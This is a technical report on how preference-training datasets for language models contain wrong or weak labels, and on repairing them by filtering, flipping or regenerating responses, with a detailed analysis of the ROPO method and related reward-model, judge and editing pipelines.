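# Repairing noisy preference datasets by regenerating responses: guarantees and risks for alignment training

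## Preference pairs, wrong labels and the options for handling them

Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and then to imitate good answers to instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Much of alignment, which means bringing the model's behaviour closer to what people want, happens in this last stage.

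The data for this stage are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Many of the labels come from paid annotators. Others come from a reward model, trained to score responses as people would, or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. All of these sources make mistakes, and in commonly used datasets a good many pairs have their labels reversed or express no real preference. Such pairs are called label noise, and their share of the dataset is the noise rate. One remedy is to keep the prompt of a doubtful pair and have a model write new responses. The new pair can be wrong too, so this remedy needs to be compared with simpler ones, such as deleting the pair.

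*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical pair from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. A user asks for the singer Demi Lovato's home address. The chosen response refuses and calls the request illegal and unethical. The rejected response gives an address and warns that it may be out of date. If the labels were swapped, the pair would train a model to give out home addresses.

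### How a pair changes the model

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer one response to another with a probability that depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

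If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. So the model already allows for some "wrong" choices, mostly between responses of similar quality.

The older way to use this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as RLHF: high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen starting model. A constant $\beta$ sets how heavily straying counts. The best possible model for this goal has a known form,

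$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

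$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The margin $m$ of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. Training lowers the loss by increasing the margins.

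How hard it pushes differs from pair to pair. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the gradient for a single pair is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Later, a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, and a pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of about 0.95. Pairs that the model ranks contrary to their labels therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues included the weight because training without it could make the model's text degenerate.

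The same weight does damage when labels are wrong. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of correct pairs to refuse requests for private addresses. A pair with its labels reversed then has a strongly negative margin, so it gets close to the maximum weight. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *ROPO* that DPO can amplify noise in this way, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that mislabelled pairs often sit where the gradient is largest. However, a correct pair that goes against the pattern of the rest of the data also has a negative margin. If nearly all pairs reward doing what the user asks, a rare pair that rewards declining will have a high loss for a while, and it may be one of the most useful pairs in the set.

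### Wrong labels, weak labels and honest disagreement

The simplest kind of noise is the reversed label. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model it by swapping the labels of each correct pair with a fixed probability, regardless of the pair's content. They model near-ties separately, with a swap probability that depends on the true reward gap, so clear pairs mostly keep the right label and close pairs are labeled almost at random. Wang, Zheng and colleagues give an example of a near-tie from HH-RLHF, in which a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Preferring either response would not be an error, but the model would learn little from the pair.

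In other pairs, both responses are bad. The label may correctly identify the less bad one, but training still raises the probability of one poor answer relative to another. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 examples from a filtered part of HH-RLHF and found a factually wrong chosen answer in over 40% of them. This only hints at how common such pairs might be, because the annotators counted errors only in the chosen answer. The figure therefore does not separate pairs where the rejected answer was right from pairs where both were wrong.

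Label noise can also depend on the content of the responses. An annotator in a hurry may favour longer responses. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, lists the same bias in LLM judges, along with biases towards the option they read first and text from their own model family. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) describes such data as a mixture in which most labels follow the true preference and a fixed share follows a biased one, such as "longer is better". A model can learn a length bias as a rule because the bias always favours longer responses, whereas random flips have no consistent direction and partly cancel out.

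Methods that cope with random label flips may fail when the flips follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF by response length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. Once the flips reached 20% of pairs, Dr.DPO, a loss designed to withstand noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO.

People can also disagree about a pair without anyone making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. It sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause and found that over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. For example, annotators split between a 356-word response and a 53-word response to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift.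 Factual errors and broken outputs contributed to only 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored disputed pairs about as decisively as undisputed ones, so a cleaning tool that relies on such a model will tend to "correct" annotators who merely have different taste. Individual annotators are not fully consistent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the same annotators gave clearly different judgments on very similar prompts.

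### Where the estimates of 20 to 40 percent come from

Papers on this subject often put the noise rate at 20 to 40%. Many, including Wang, Liu and colleagues, cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiled noise rates from earlier work. Only one of the ten rows in its table covers human annotators, crowd workers who gave wrong preferences in 19 to 37% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The other nine rows are error rates of reward models and of language models acting as annotators, so the 20 to 40% range is weak evidence about datasets with human labels.

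A more direct estimate comes from counting the pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected response higher. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their scores. *RLTHF* (2025) used one model trained on the dataset's own labels, for both HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an independent reward model on several newer open datasets.

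| Dataset | Share of pairs | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 25% | ten reward models, on average, prefer the rejected response | Wang, Zheng and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF; TL;DR | 25%; 20% | one reward model prefers the rejected response | *RLTHF* |
| TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer | 20–30% | an independent reward model does not confirm the label | Djuhera and colleagues |
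| MultiPref; HelpSteer2 | 39%; 24% | annotators disagree, beyond ties and slight preferences | Zhang and colleagues |

These figures agree fairly well, but none of them is a count of reversed labels, because when a reward model and an annotator differ, either may be wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set to check this. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the most negative scores, so most of those labels were probably reversed. It agreed on 54% of the pairs with scores near zero, which is about chance, and on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest scores.

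The method can also miss errors. A reward model trained on labels that favour long answers will score long answers higher too, so its scores won't reveal the errors this bias caused.

Agreement rates between annotators also need care, because the rate of disagreement can exceed the rate of wrong labels. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63%. If every pair had a right answer and two labellers erred independently at the same rate $e$, they would agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Under those assumptions, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller erred on only about 16% of pairs, although the two disagreed on 27%. It is safest to read "20 to 40 percent" as the share of pairs open to doubt, and to assume that the share of truly reversed labels is lower.

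### How much wrong labels cost

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the effect of label noise. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct by definition, corrupted some of the labels, and used DPO to train a small language model (T5-Large, 770 million parameters) on summarization and dialogue. They then measured its win rate, which is how often its responses beat those of the model before preference training. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise. At 50%, where labels carry no information, it did worse than the model it started from.

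Newer measurements are similar. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with GPT-5 as the judge. The win rate was 85.4% with the original labels, 80.4% with 20% of them flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. The corresponding win rates for Qwen-3-1.7B were 75.4%, 68.2% and 58.2%. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of labels lowered DPO's performance by 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a common test of how well models follow instructions.

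Such flips add to the errors already in the dataset. If a quarter of the labels were already reversed, flipping a random 20% would raise the noise rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%. That would help explain why the second step hurt both models more than the first, since Gao and colleagues also found the steepest losses at high noise rates.

### Four things to do with a doubtful pair

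Liang and colleagues mention a mislabeled preference pair whose prompt is meant to train occupational discrimination out of a model. Suppose the prompt asks whether a garage should prefer a man for a mechanic's job. One response explains that sex is no reason to prefer a candidate and suggests looking at training and experience. The other says that men are better suited to the work, and an annotator has mistakenly marked it as chosen.

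A robust loss leaves the pair in the dataset unchanged and alters the training formula so that wrong labels do less harm. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives an overview of the variants. One treats every label as a probability instead of a certainty, another reweights the loss to offset the expected effect of wrong labels, and others give less weight to pairs that look unreliable. In the garage pair, the discriminatory response is still labelled as the chosen one, so a robust loss can at best ignore the pair. It may also ignore correct pairs. For example, the loss that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose has almost no gradient for pairs with a strongly negative margin, which can include rare but correct ones.

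Filtering deletes pairs judged doubtful, which removes the prompt along with any wrong label. If the dataset has only a handful of prompts about hiring, the model may then learn nothing about the subject. Filtering also needs a signal that can find the errors. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose two responses their reward model scored far apart. This helped when the errors fell mostly on close pairs, even though a good setting discarded more than half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which affect clear pairs as often as close ones. The strictest settings hurt in every case because too little data remained. Gao and colleagues chose not to replace the deleted pairs because collecting new ones can be too expensive.

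Label flipping swaps the chosen and rejected marks and keeps both responses. For the garage pair this is the ideal repair, and it requires no work beyond finding the pair. If the original label was right, however, the swap introduces an error. Flipping a group of suspect pairs increases the number of correct labels only if more than half of them were reversed. Flipping cannot help with near-ties, and when both responses are bad it only marks the other bad one as chosen.

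The standard ways to handle wrong preference labels are to flip them or to filter out the affected pairs. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) defines data cleaning as finding unreliable pairs and then removing or correcting them. None of the 13 methods it compares generates new text.

Regeneration replaces one or both responses of a doubtful pair with new text from a model. Liang and colleagues used it to recover prompts that their filter had removed. It keeps the prompt about the garage, and it is the only one of the four options that can help when both original responses are bad. However, no human has compared the two responses in the new pair, so the label depends on an assumption built into the method or on the judgment of a reward model or an LLM judge. The replacement error rate is the share of new pairs whose chosen response is actually the worse one. If a method keeps the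 response about men being better suited and marks it as chosen over a fairer, newly written one, the repaired pair still trains the model to prefer the less fair response, as the original pair did.

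## How loss-guided regeneration works, step by step

ROPO, short for robust preference optimization, repairs a preference dataset while a model trains on it. Liang and colleagues presented it at ICML 2025. It needs no reward model or LLM judge because it uses only the model being trained. The model's loss on each pair determines which pairs to drop. The model then generates new responses, and its loss determines which new pair to keep.

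*Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed only a loss function that copes with wrong labels. A revised preprint added filtering and regeneration. The ICML version keeps all three parts and adds tests under four "practical" kinds of noise besides random label flips. The formulas and settings below come from the revised preprint.

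### One round of repair

One of the datasets that Liang and colleagues used is UltraFeedback Binarized, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with two responses that language models wrote and GPT-4 scored. On a dataset of that size, one round goes as follows:

1. Train the model on the data with the robust loss.
2. Compute the model's loss on every pair and rank the pairs.
3. Drop the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, here 12,800.
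4. For each dropped prompt, sample K = 3 new responses from the model, 38,400 in total.
5. Combine each new response with each of the two original responses. This gives 2K = 6 candidate pairs per prompt, and in all of them the original response is the chosen one and the new response the rejected one. Add the candidate with the lowest loss to the dataset.

The new pairs replace the dropped ones, so the dataset keeps its size and all of its prompts. Training has to come before ranking, because every margin is zero until the model is trained.

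Liang and colleagues call the last two steps "robustness-guided rejection sampling", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses nearly the same term. The name can mislead because ROPO uses the new response as the bad example. In other work on preference training, rejection sampling usually means using a reward model to pick the best of several new responses as a good example.

Liang and colleagues derive the rule of dropping the highest-loss pairs from an optimization problem. They give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, require the weights to add up to the number of pairs to keep, and minimize the weighted loss over both the model and the weights. For any given model, the best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest, since moving weight from a high-loss pair to a low-loss pair always reduces the total. ROPO then alternates between training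 on the selected pairs and selecting again. This procedure can drop correct pairs that the model has not learned yet, because dropping them reduces the total just as dropping mislabeled pairs does.

The share of data to drop is a fixed setting. Liang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30%, found that the two higher values worked better, and recommend 20% because a larger share risks removing good data. They link this result to noise rates of 20 to 30%, citing Gao and colleagues. They acknowledge that a fixed share can remove too much or too little when the noise rate is unknown.

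### The robust loss

For a pair with margin $m$, the loss is

$$\ell = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] + \frac{4\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss. The second part, $\sigma(-m)$, is a regularizer, a term that restrains training. It equals the model's estimate of the probability that the pair's label is wrong. It never exceeds 1, whereas the DPO loss grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative. The regularizer is weighted $\alpha$ times as heavily as the DPO loss. Liang and colleagues mainly used $\alpha = 14$, which gives the DPO loss a weight of about 0.25 and the regularizer a weight of about 3.48.

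What matters for training is how strongly each pair pulls on the model. In DPO the pull is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. In ROPO it is proportional to

$$w = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[1 + \alpha\,\sigma(m)\big]$$

The fraction in front scales the weight so that its highest value is 1. With $\alpha = 14$, the weight peaks at a margin just below zero, where the model is undecided. As the margin becomes strongly negative, the weight falls towards that fraction's value, about a quarter. Liang and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 6, 14 and 30, chosen so that this floor would be about a half, a quarter and an eighth, respectively.

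| Margin | DPO loss | ROPO loss | DPO weight | ROPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 4.08 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.91 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

In DPO, a pair with a margin of −3 has 20 times as much influence on training as a pair with a margin of 3, compared with only 2.3 times as much in ROPO. Mislabeled pairs therefore do much less damage in ROPO, but rare correct pairs with a margin of −3 lose just as much influence.

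Swapping a pair's labels changes its margin from $m$ to $-m$, and the regularizer's values at these two margins always add up to 1. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, call losses with such a constant sum symmetric and build their method on them. The DPO loss is not symmetric. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the regularizer has the same optimum with and without random label flips.

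Despite these advantages, Liang and colleagues give two reasons to keep the DPO loss. Its stronger pull may help when the data are clean, and it leads to "softer" preferences, which could help to avoid discrimination against minorities. To see how much softer, suppose that 60% of people prefer response A to response B, that the labels record this split faithfully, and that the model can fit any probability. The DPO loss alone is lowest when the model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. The regularizer alone is lowest at 100%, so the minority's preference disappears. The combined loss is lowest at about 88% with $\alpha = 14$ and at about 80% with $\alpha = 6$. The DPO loss therefore preserves some of the disagreement, but with the recommended $\alpha = 14$, the minority's share still falls from 40% to about 12%.

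### Why both losses rank the pairs identically

The DPO loss and the regularizer both fall steadily as the margin rises, and so does any weighted sum of the two. For a fixed model, the DPO loss and the robust loss therefore rank the pairs in the same order, and the worst 20% are the same pairs under either loss, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This conclusion is deduced from the formula, not taken from Liang and colleagues.

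Liang and colleagues trained one Llama-2-7B model on TL;DR with the ROPO loss and another with the DPO loss, then ranked the pairs by the loss each model was trained with. Noisy pairs made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth for the ROPO model and about 34% for the DPO model. The gap comes from the models, because ranking the ROPO model's pairs by the DPO loss would have given the same 60%. The difference therefore doesn't support their conclusion that their regularizer can distinguish noisy pairs from clean ones and the DPO loss cannot.

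The robust loss matters because of how it trains the model. With DPO's weighting, the model probably learns over time to fit many of the wrong labels. Those pairs then have a low loss, so ranking by loss can't find them. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that the gap between the losses of noisy and clean pairs narrowed as DPO training went on. A developer who trains with DPO and only afterwards uses the ROPO loss to filter the data would gain nothing from the switch.

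The argument covers only losses that fall steadily as the margin grows. IPO, another variant of DPO that Liang and colleagues tested, uses a squared loss that is lowest at a margin of 0.5 and rises on both sides. A pair with a margin of 3 has a higher loss than a pair with a margin of 1, so filtering by IPO loss could remove the pairs on which the model's preference most strongly matches the label.

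Even at the better figure of 60%, about two in five of the highest-loss pairs did not count as noisy. Some of them may have had wrong labels in the original dataset, but others were presumably sound and would still go through the same repair.

### Why the new response is always the rejected one

ROPO assumes that the original response in a new pair is better than the model's own output. Liang and colleagues argue that marking the model's output as worse suppresses harmful information in its responses and makes them more diverse. The effect on diversity makes sense because a sampled response tends to be one that the model is likely to give, so lowering its probability leaves more for other responses.

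Both reasons concern the benefits of making the model's current output less likely, but they don't show that the original response is better, which is what the label means. If the new response is excellent, training on the pair still makes the model less likely to produce it.

The assumption is more plausible for some data than for others. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) describes SPIN, an earlier method that also treats a model's own output as the worse response. SPIN always uses a human-written response as the better one, whereas ROPO may use one that the annotator rejected. The responses in UltraFeedback come from a range of language models, and those written by a stronger model may well be better than anything a 7-billion-parameter model produces, though this becomes less likely as the model in training improves.

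Recent work suggests that a model's own output may not be the most useful rejected response, even when it is certainly wrong. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics problems, where software can check the answers. The chosen response was always a correct solution from a stronger model, and the rejected response was always wrong. For each model, they varied only the source of the wrong answers. On the programming problems, wrong answers from smaller models led to better results than the model's own in all 18 combinations they tried. For a 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own wrong answers with those of a 1-billion-parameter model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

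Cai and colleagues suggest that a trained model's errors are often near misses to which it already assigns high probability, which leaves little contrast to learn from. They also found that rejected responses worked better when the reference model assigned them a lower probability. ROPO instead selects rejected responses with a low implicit reward, so this finding does not show that ROPO selects useful ones.

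### A worked example

In the earlier prompt about the garage, the annotator mistakenly marked the discriminatory response as chosen over the fair one. Suppose that after a round of training the fair response has an implicit reward of 2 and the discriminatory one has 0. (The rewards in this example are invented.) With the annotator's label, the margin is 0 − 2 = −2 and the loss is 3.60, so ROPO will probably drop the pair.

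Liang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for dialogue. An implicit reward of 2 then means that training has made the whole response $e^{20}$ times (nearly 500 million times) as likely as it was under the reference model. For a response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), this is equivalent to making each token about 10% more likely.

The model now writes three new responses to the prompt, with implicit rewards of 2, 0 and −1. ROPO forms six candidates:

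| Chosen (original) | Rejected (new) | Margin | Loss ($\alpha = 14$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair (2) | first (2) | 0 | 1.91 |
| fair (2) | second (0) | 2 | 0.45 |
| fair (2) | third (−1) | 3 | 0.18 |
| discriminatory (0) | first (2) | −2 | 3.60 |
| discriminatory (0) | second (0) | 0 | 1.91 |
| discriminatory (0) | third (−1) | 1 | 1.02 |

The third candidate has the lowest loss, so it enters the dataset. The fair response is now the chosen one, and the discriminatory response is gone. If the third candidate really is worse than the fair response, ROPO has repaired the pair.

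### How selection re-judges the original pair

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. A candidate's margin is the implicit reward of an original response minus that of a new response, and the candidates include every combination of the two. The pair with the largest margin, and so the lowest loss, therefore always joins the original response the model rates highest to the new response it rates lowest. This too is this report's deduction from the formulas. The five implicit rewards are enough to identify the pair with the lowest loss, without computing all six losses.

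It also means that selection in effect re-ranks the original pair, although no step compares the two original responses directly. If a dropped pair has a negative margin, the model rates the rejected response above the chosen one, and the rejected response always becomes the chosen response of the new pair. In effect, ROPO flips the label and replaces the originally chosen response with new text. ROPO keeps the annotator's choice only when a dropped pair has a positive margin, which can happen if fewer than 20% of all pairs have negative margins.

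In the garage example, this second judgment helped because the annotator was wrong and the model was right. But the model can also be wrong. In a dataset that mostly rewards doing what the user asks, it may rate a response that gives out a private address above a refusal. ROPO may then replace a correct pair that rewards refusing with one whose chosen response gives out the address. Deleting the correct pair would only remove an example of protecting privacy, but replacing it may train the model to disclose private information, depending on what the new response says.

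The implicit reward is also a rough guide to quality, because it measures only how much training has changed a response's probability. If the trained model and the reference model assign a response the same probability, its implicit reward is zero, whether the response is harmful or harmless. In the example, the third new response lost because training had made it less likely, but it may not have been the worst of the three. The implicit reward also depends on which reference model is used. When Liang and colleagues measured losses after the second pass over the data, they used the model from the end of the first pass as the reference, so the implicit rewards reflected only what the model learned in the second pass.

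The selection rule also sets no minimum standard. Suppose the chosen response in a dropped pair has an implicit reward of −1 and the rejected one has 0, while the three new responses have 2, 1 and 1. The best candidate has a margin of −1 and a loss of 2.87, the same as the pair it replaces, and ROPO still adds it to the dataset. Such cases need not be rare, because responses sampled from the current model have an average implicit reward of zero or more. This average is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current model and the reference model, which measures how much they differ and is never negative. Sampling more responses per prompt would tend to lower the selected pair's loss, but only because the lowest of ten rewards is usually lower than the lowest of three, so the pair's label could still be wrong.

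## Regeneration guided by reward models, judges and targeted edits

In ROPO, the model being trained chooses each new pair. Most other methods use a second model to score fresh responses, edit an existing one or write the better response. Developers generally use these methods to build whole datasets rather than to replace only the doubtful pairs. The results therefore show how useful the new pairs are for training, but are weaker evidence of how well they would repair a noisy dataset.

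### Sampling many responses and scoring them

Statistical rejection sampling is an early example. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, first trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preference pairs. It reads a prompt with two responses and estimates the probability that people would prefer the first. They then built new pairs for a much smaller language model, with 770 million parameters:

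1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt from the small model, before any preference training.
2. Have the reward model compare each response with a baseline response, and convert the resulting probability into a reward.
3. Keep 8 of the 64 through a random procedure that favours high rewards.
4. Group the 8 into 4 pairs, and have the reward model label the better response in each.

In step 3, a response with reward $r$ is accepted on each pass with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that worked best, a response one point below the top has a 14% chance. The accepted responses approximate a sample from the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, with $r$ taken from the reward model. $\beta$ sets how far to trust the reward model.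 A value near zero keeps only the top-scoring responses, and a very large value keeps all of them.

Liu and colleagues trained the small model with the DPO loss on three kinds of pairs, producing three models. The language model PaLM 2-L judged their responses against reference responses, and human raters picked the best of the three models' responses.

| Training pairs | TL;DR, judge's win rate | HH-RLHF, judge's win rate | TL;DR, raters' first choice | HH-RLHF, raters' first choice |
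|---|---|---|---|---|
| original human pairs | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| ordinary samples, labeled by the reward model | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| rejection sampling, labeled by the reward model | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

On HH-RLHF, nearly all of the gain in the judge's win rate came from using new responses with new labels, and the selection in step 3 added little. On TL;DR, the judge slightly preferred the model trained on ordinary samples to the one trained on the original pairs, but raters chose it half as often. When Liu and colleagues relied more on the reward model by running a knockout tournament among the 8 responses, the trained model's win rate rose from 92.4% to 93.4% according to the reward model but stayed at about 72% according to the judge.

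The labels here come entirely from the reward model, which agreed with the human label on 73% of held-out pairs for TL;DR and 70% for HH-RLHF. Because the reward model was trained on human labels, it can pass their biases on to the new pairs.

West-of-N, a 2024 method for producing reward-model training data, uses the scores more aggressively by sampling N responses and pairing the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. A rough calculation shows how this reduces labeling errors. If each score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error with the same variance, both normally distributed, the scorer ranks two random responses correctly 75% of the time, about as well as the reward model of Liu and colleagues. When it picks the best and worst of eight responses, only about 4% of pairs are labeled wrongly.

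However, the top-scoring response tends to be one whose score is too high. If the errors come from overrating long answers, the average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses is about 2.5 times as large as in pairs of random responses labeled by the same scorer. The new data would then have far fewer reversed labels but a stronger length bias.

More recent pipelines often replace the reward model with an LLM judge. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected eight responses per prompt, four from the 8-billion-parameter model they were training and four from other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9. Training on pairs built from these separate scores, which used the simplest instructions, gave the best average benchmark result, 43.5. The average was 41.5 when the judge compared two responses side by side and 40.3 when it also had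 to follow detailed guidelines and explain its judgment.

He and colleagues also compared this judge with a specialized reward model. The reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard test of how well such models rank responses, and the judge scored 84.0. Yet the judge's pairs led to results that were 1.4 points better on average. A scorer's benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the value of the pairs it produces.

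He and colleagues recommend pairs of good responses whose scores differ by 2 or 3 points, because they think smaller gaps make the label unreliable and larger ones make the comparison trivial. Choosing pairs this way, and mixing the model's own responses with those of others, added 2.5 points.

### Editing the rejected response

Two sampled responses usually differ in many ways, such as length, structure and tone, and the model can learn from any of these differences. Editing one response to produce the other keeps most of the text the same. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), describes a step called bridging, in which a language model receives both responses in a pair and changes the rejected one only where it falls short, using the chosen one as a guide. The edited text replaces the original chosen response, and the unedited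 text stays as the rejected one.

If the annotator had labeled the garage pair correctly, the editor would replace the claim that men are better suited to the work with the point that sex is no reason to prefer a candidate, and leave the rest of that response alone. This can help because any text that the two responses share before the first edit appears in both halves of the bracket in the DPO gradient and cancels, so it has no effect on training. A second step in Jiang's method gives extra weight to the words that differ. Jiang reports that the two steps together improve on DPO in question answering and mathematical reasoning.

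Bridging relies on the editor to improve the response, but it takes the direction of the preference from the original label. If the labels were reversed, the editor would be given the fair response to fix and the discriminatory response as a guide. If it followed the guide, it would write bias into a fair answer, and training would favour the biased version. A well-behaved editor might only polish the fair answer, which would remove the discriminatory text from the dataset, but that repair would depend on the editor's own values. Bridging is therefore better suited to refining correctly labelled pairs than to repairing reversed ones.

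An editor can also work from a checklist instead of a better response. In *StageWell*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese emotional-support conversations, using a checklist that covers safety, quality and whether a response suits the current stage of the conversation. They applied it to the outputs of fine-tuned models, kept the flawed outputs as rejected responses and used targeted rewrites as the chosen ones. The label's accuracy depends on whether the flaw was real and the rewrite fixed it.

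Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the data on four models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average quality score from 2.67 to 3.82, and DPO on the 1,849 edited pairs raised it to 3.99. The rate of critical safety failures fell from 20.2% to 4.0% after fine-tuning and to 3.5% after DPO. Most of the gain therefore came before DPO on the edited pairs. The researchers used the same checklist to assess the rewrites and the trained models, so a response that satisfied the checklist without helping anyone would have counted as a success in both cases.

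One clear advantage of the edited pairs is that the model could not learn much from length, since the chosen responses averaged 44 characters and the rejected ones 46.

### Degrading good answers and correcting bad ones

RMBoost, another method from 2024, chooses the preference label before generating the second response. It asks a language model to write a response that is better or worse than a given one in specified respects. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to a medical question-answering system at Alibaba, starting from users' likes and dislikes. These signals were noisy, especially the dislikes. In a random sample, 96% of the likes seemed reasonable, but only 76% of the dislikes did.

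In the Quark pipeline, one model reads a conversation, analyses the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and predicts whether the user liked it. This helps screen out feedback that makes little sense. A language model then rewrites the answer. If the user liked the original answer, the rewrite weakens its strengths and becomes the rejected response. If the user disliked it, the rewrite corrects its weaknesses and becomes the chosen response. The pipeline also samples some new responses at varying levels of randomness, and an LLM judge checks all the pairs.

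A new pair can therefore be wrong because of the user, the analysing model, the rewriter or the judge. The analysing model was right about likes and dislikes in only 61% of test cases. Even a sincere user reaction can mislead. For example, someone might dislike an answer saying that antibiotics won't cure a cold, and a rewrite that pleased them could give worse medical advice.

Xu and colleagues report a pairwise accuracy of 92% for pairs that include real user behaviour and 83% for purely synthetic pairs. They do not define accuracy alongside these figures or name who judged it. The 92% matches the sum of the two counts of right pairs in their table, which lists 59 right and 5 wrong for liked answers and 33 right and 3 wrong for disliked ones. It is less clear what the 83% measures, because the text gives it as the accuracy of the synthetic pairs, but the table lists 83 to 17 as a comparison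 between the two kinds of pairs.

If both figures are the share of correct labels, the replacement error rates are 8% and 17%. With about 100 pairs in each group, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so the advantage of real user behaviour could be much smaller than it looks.

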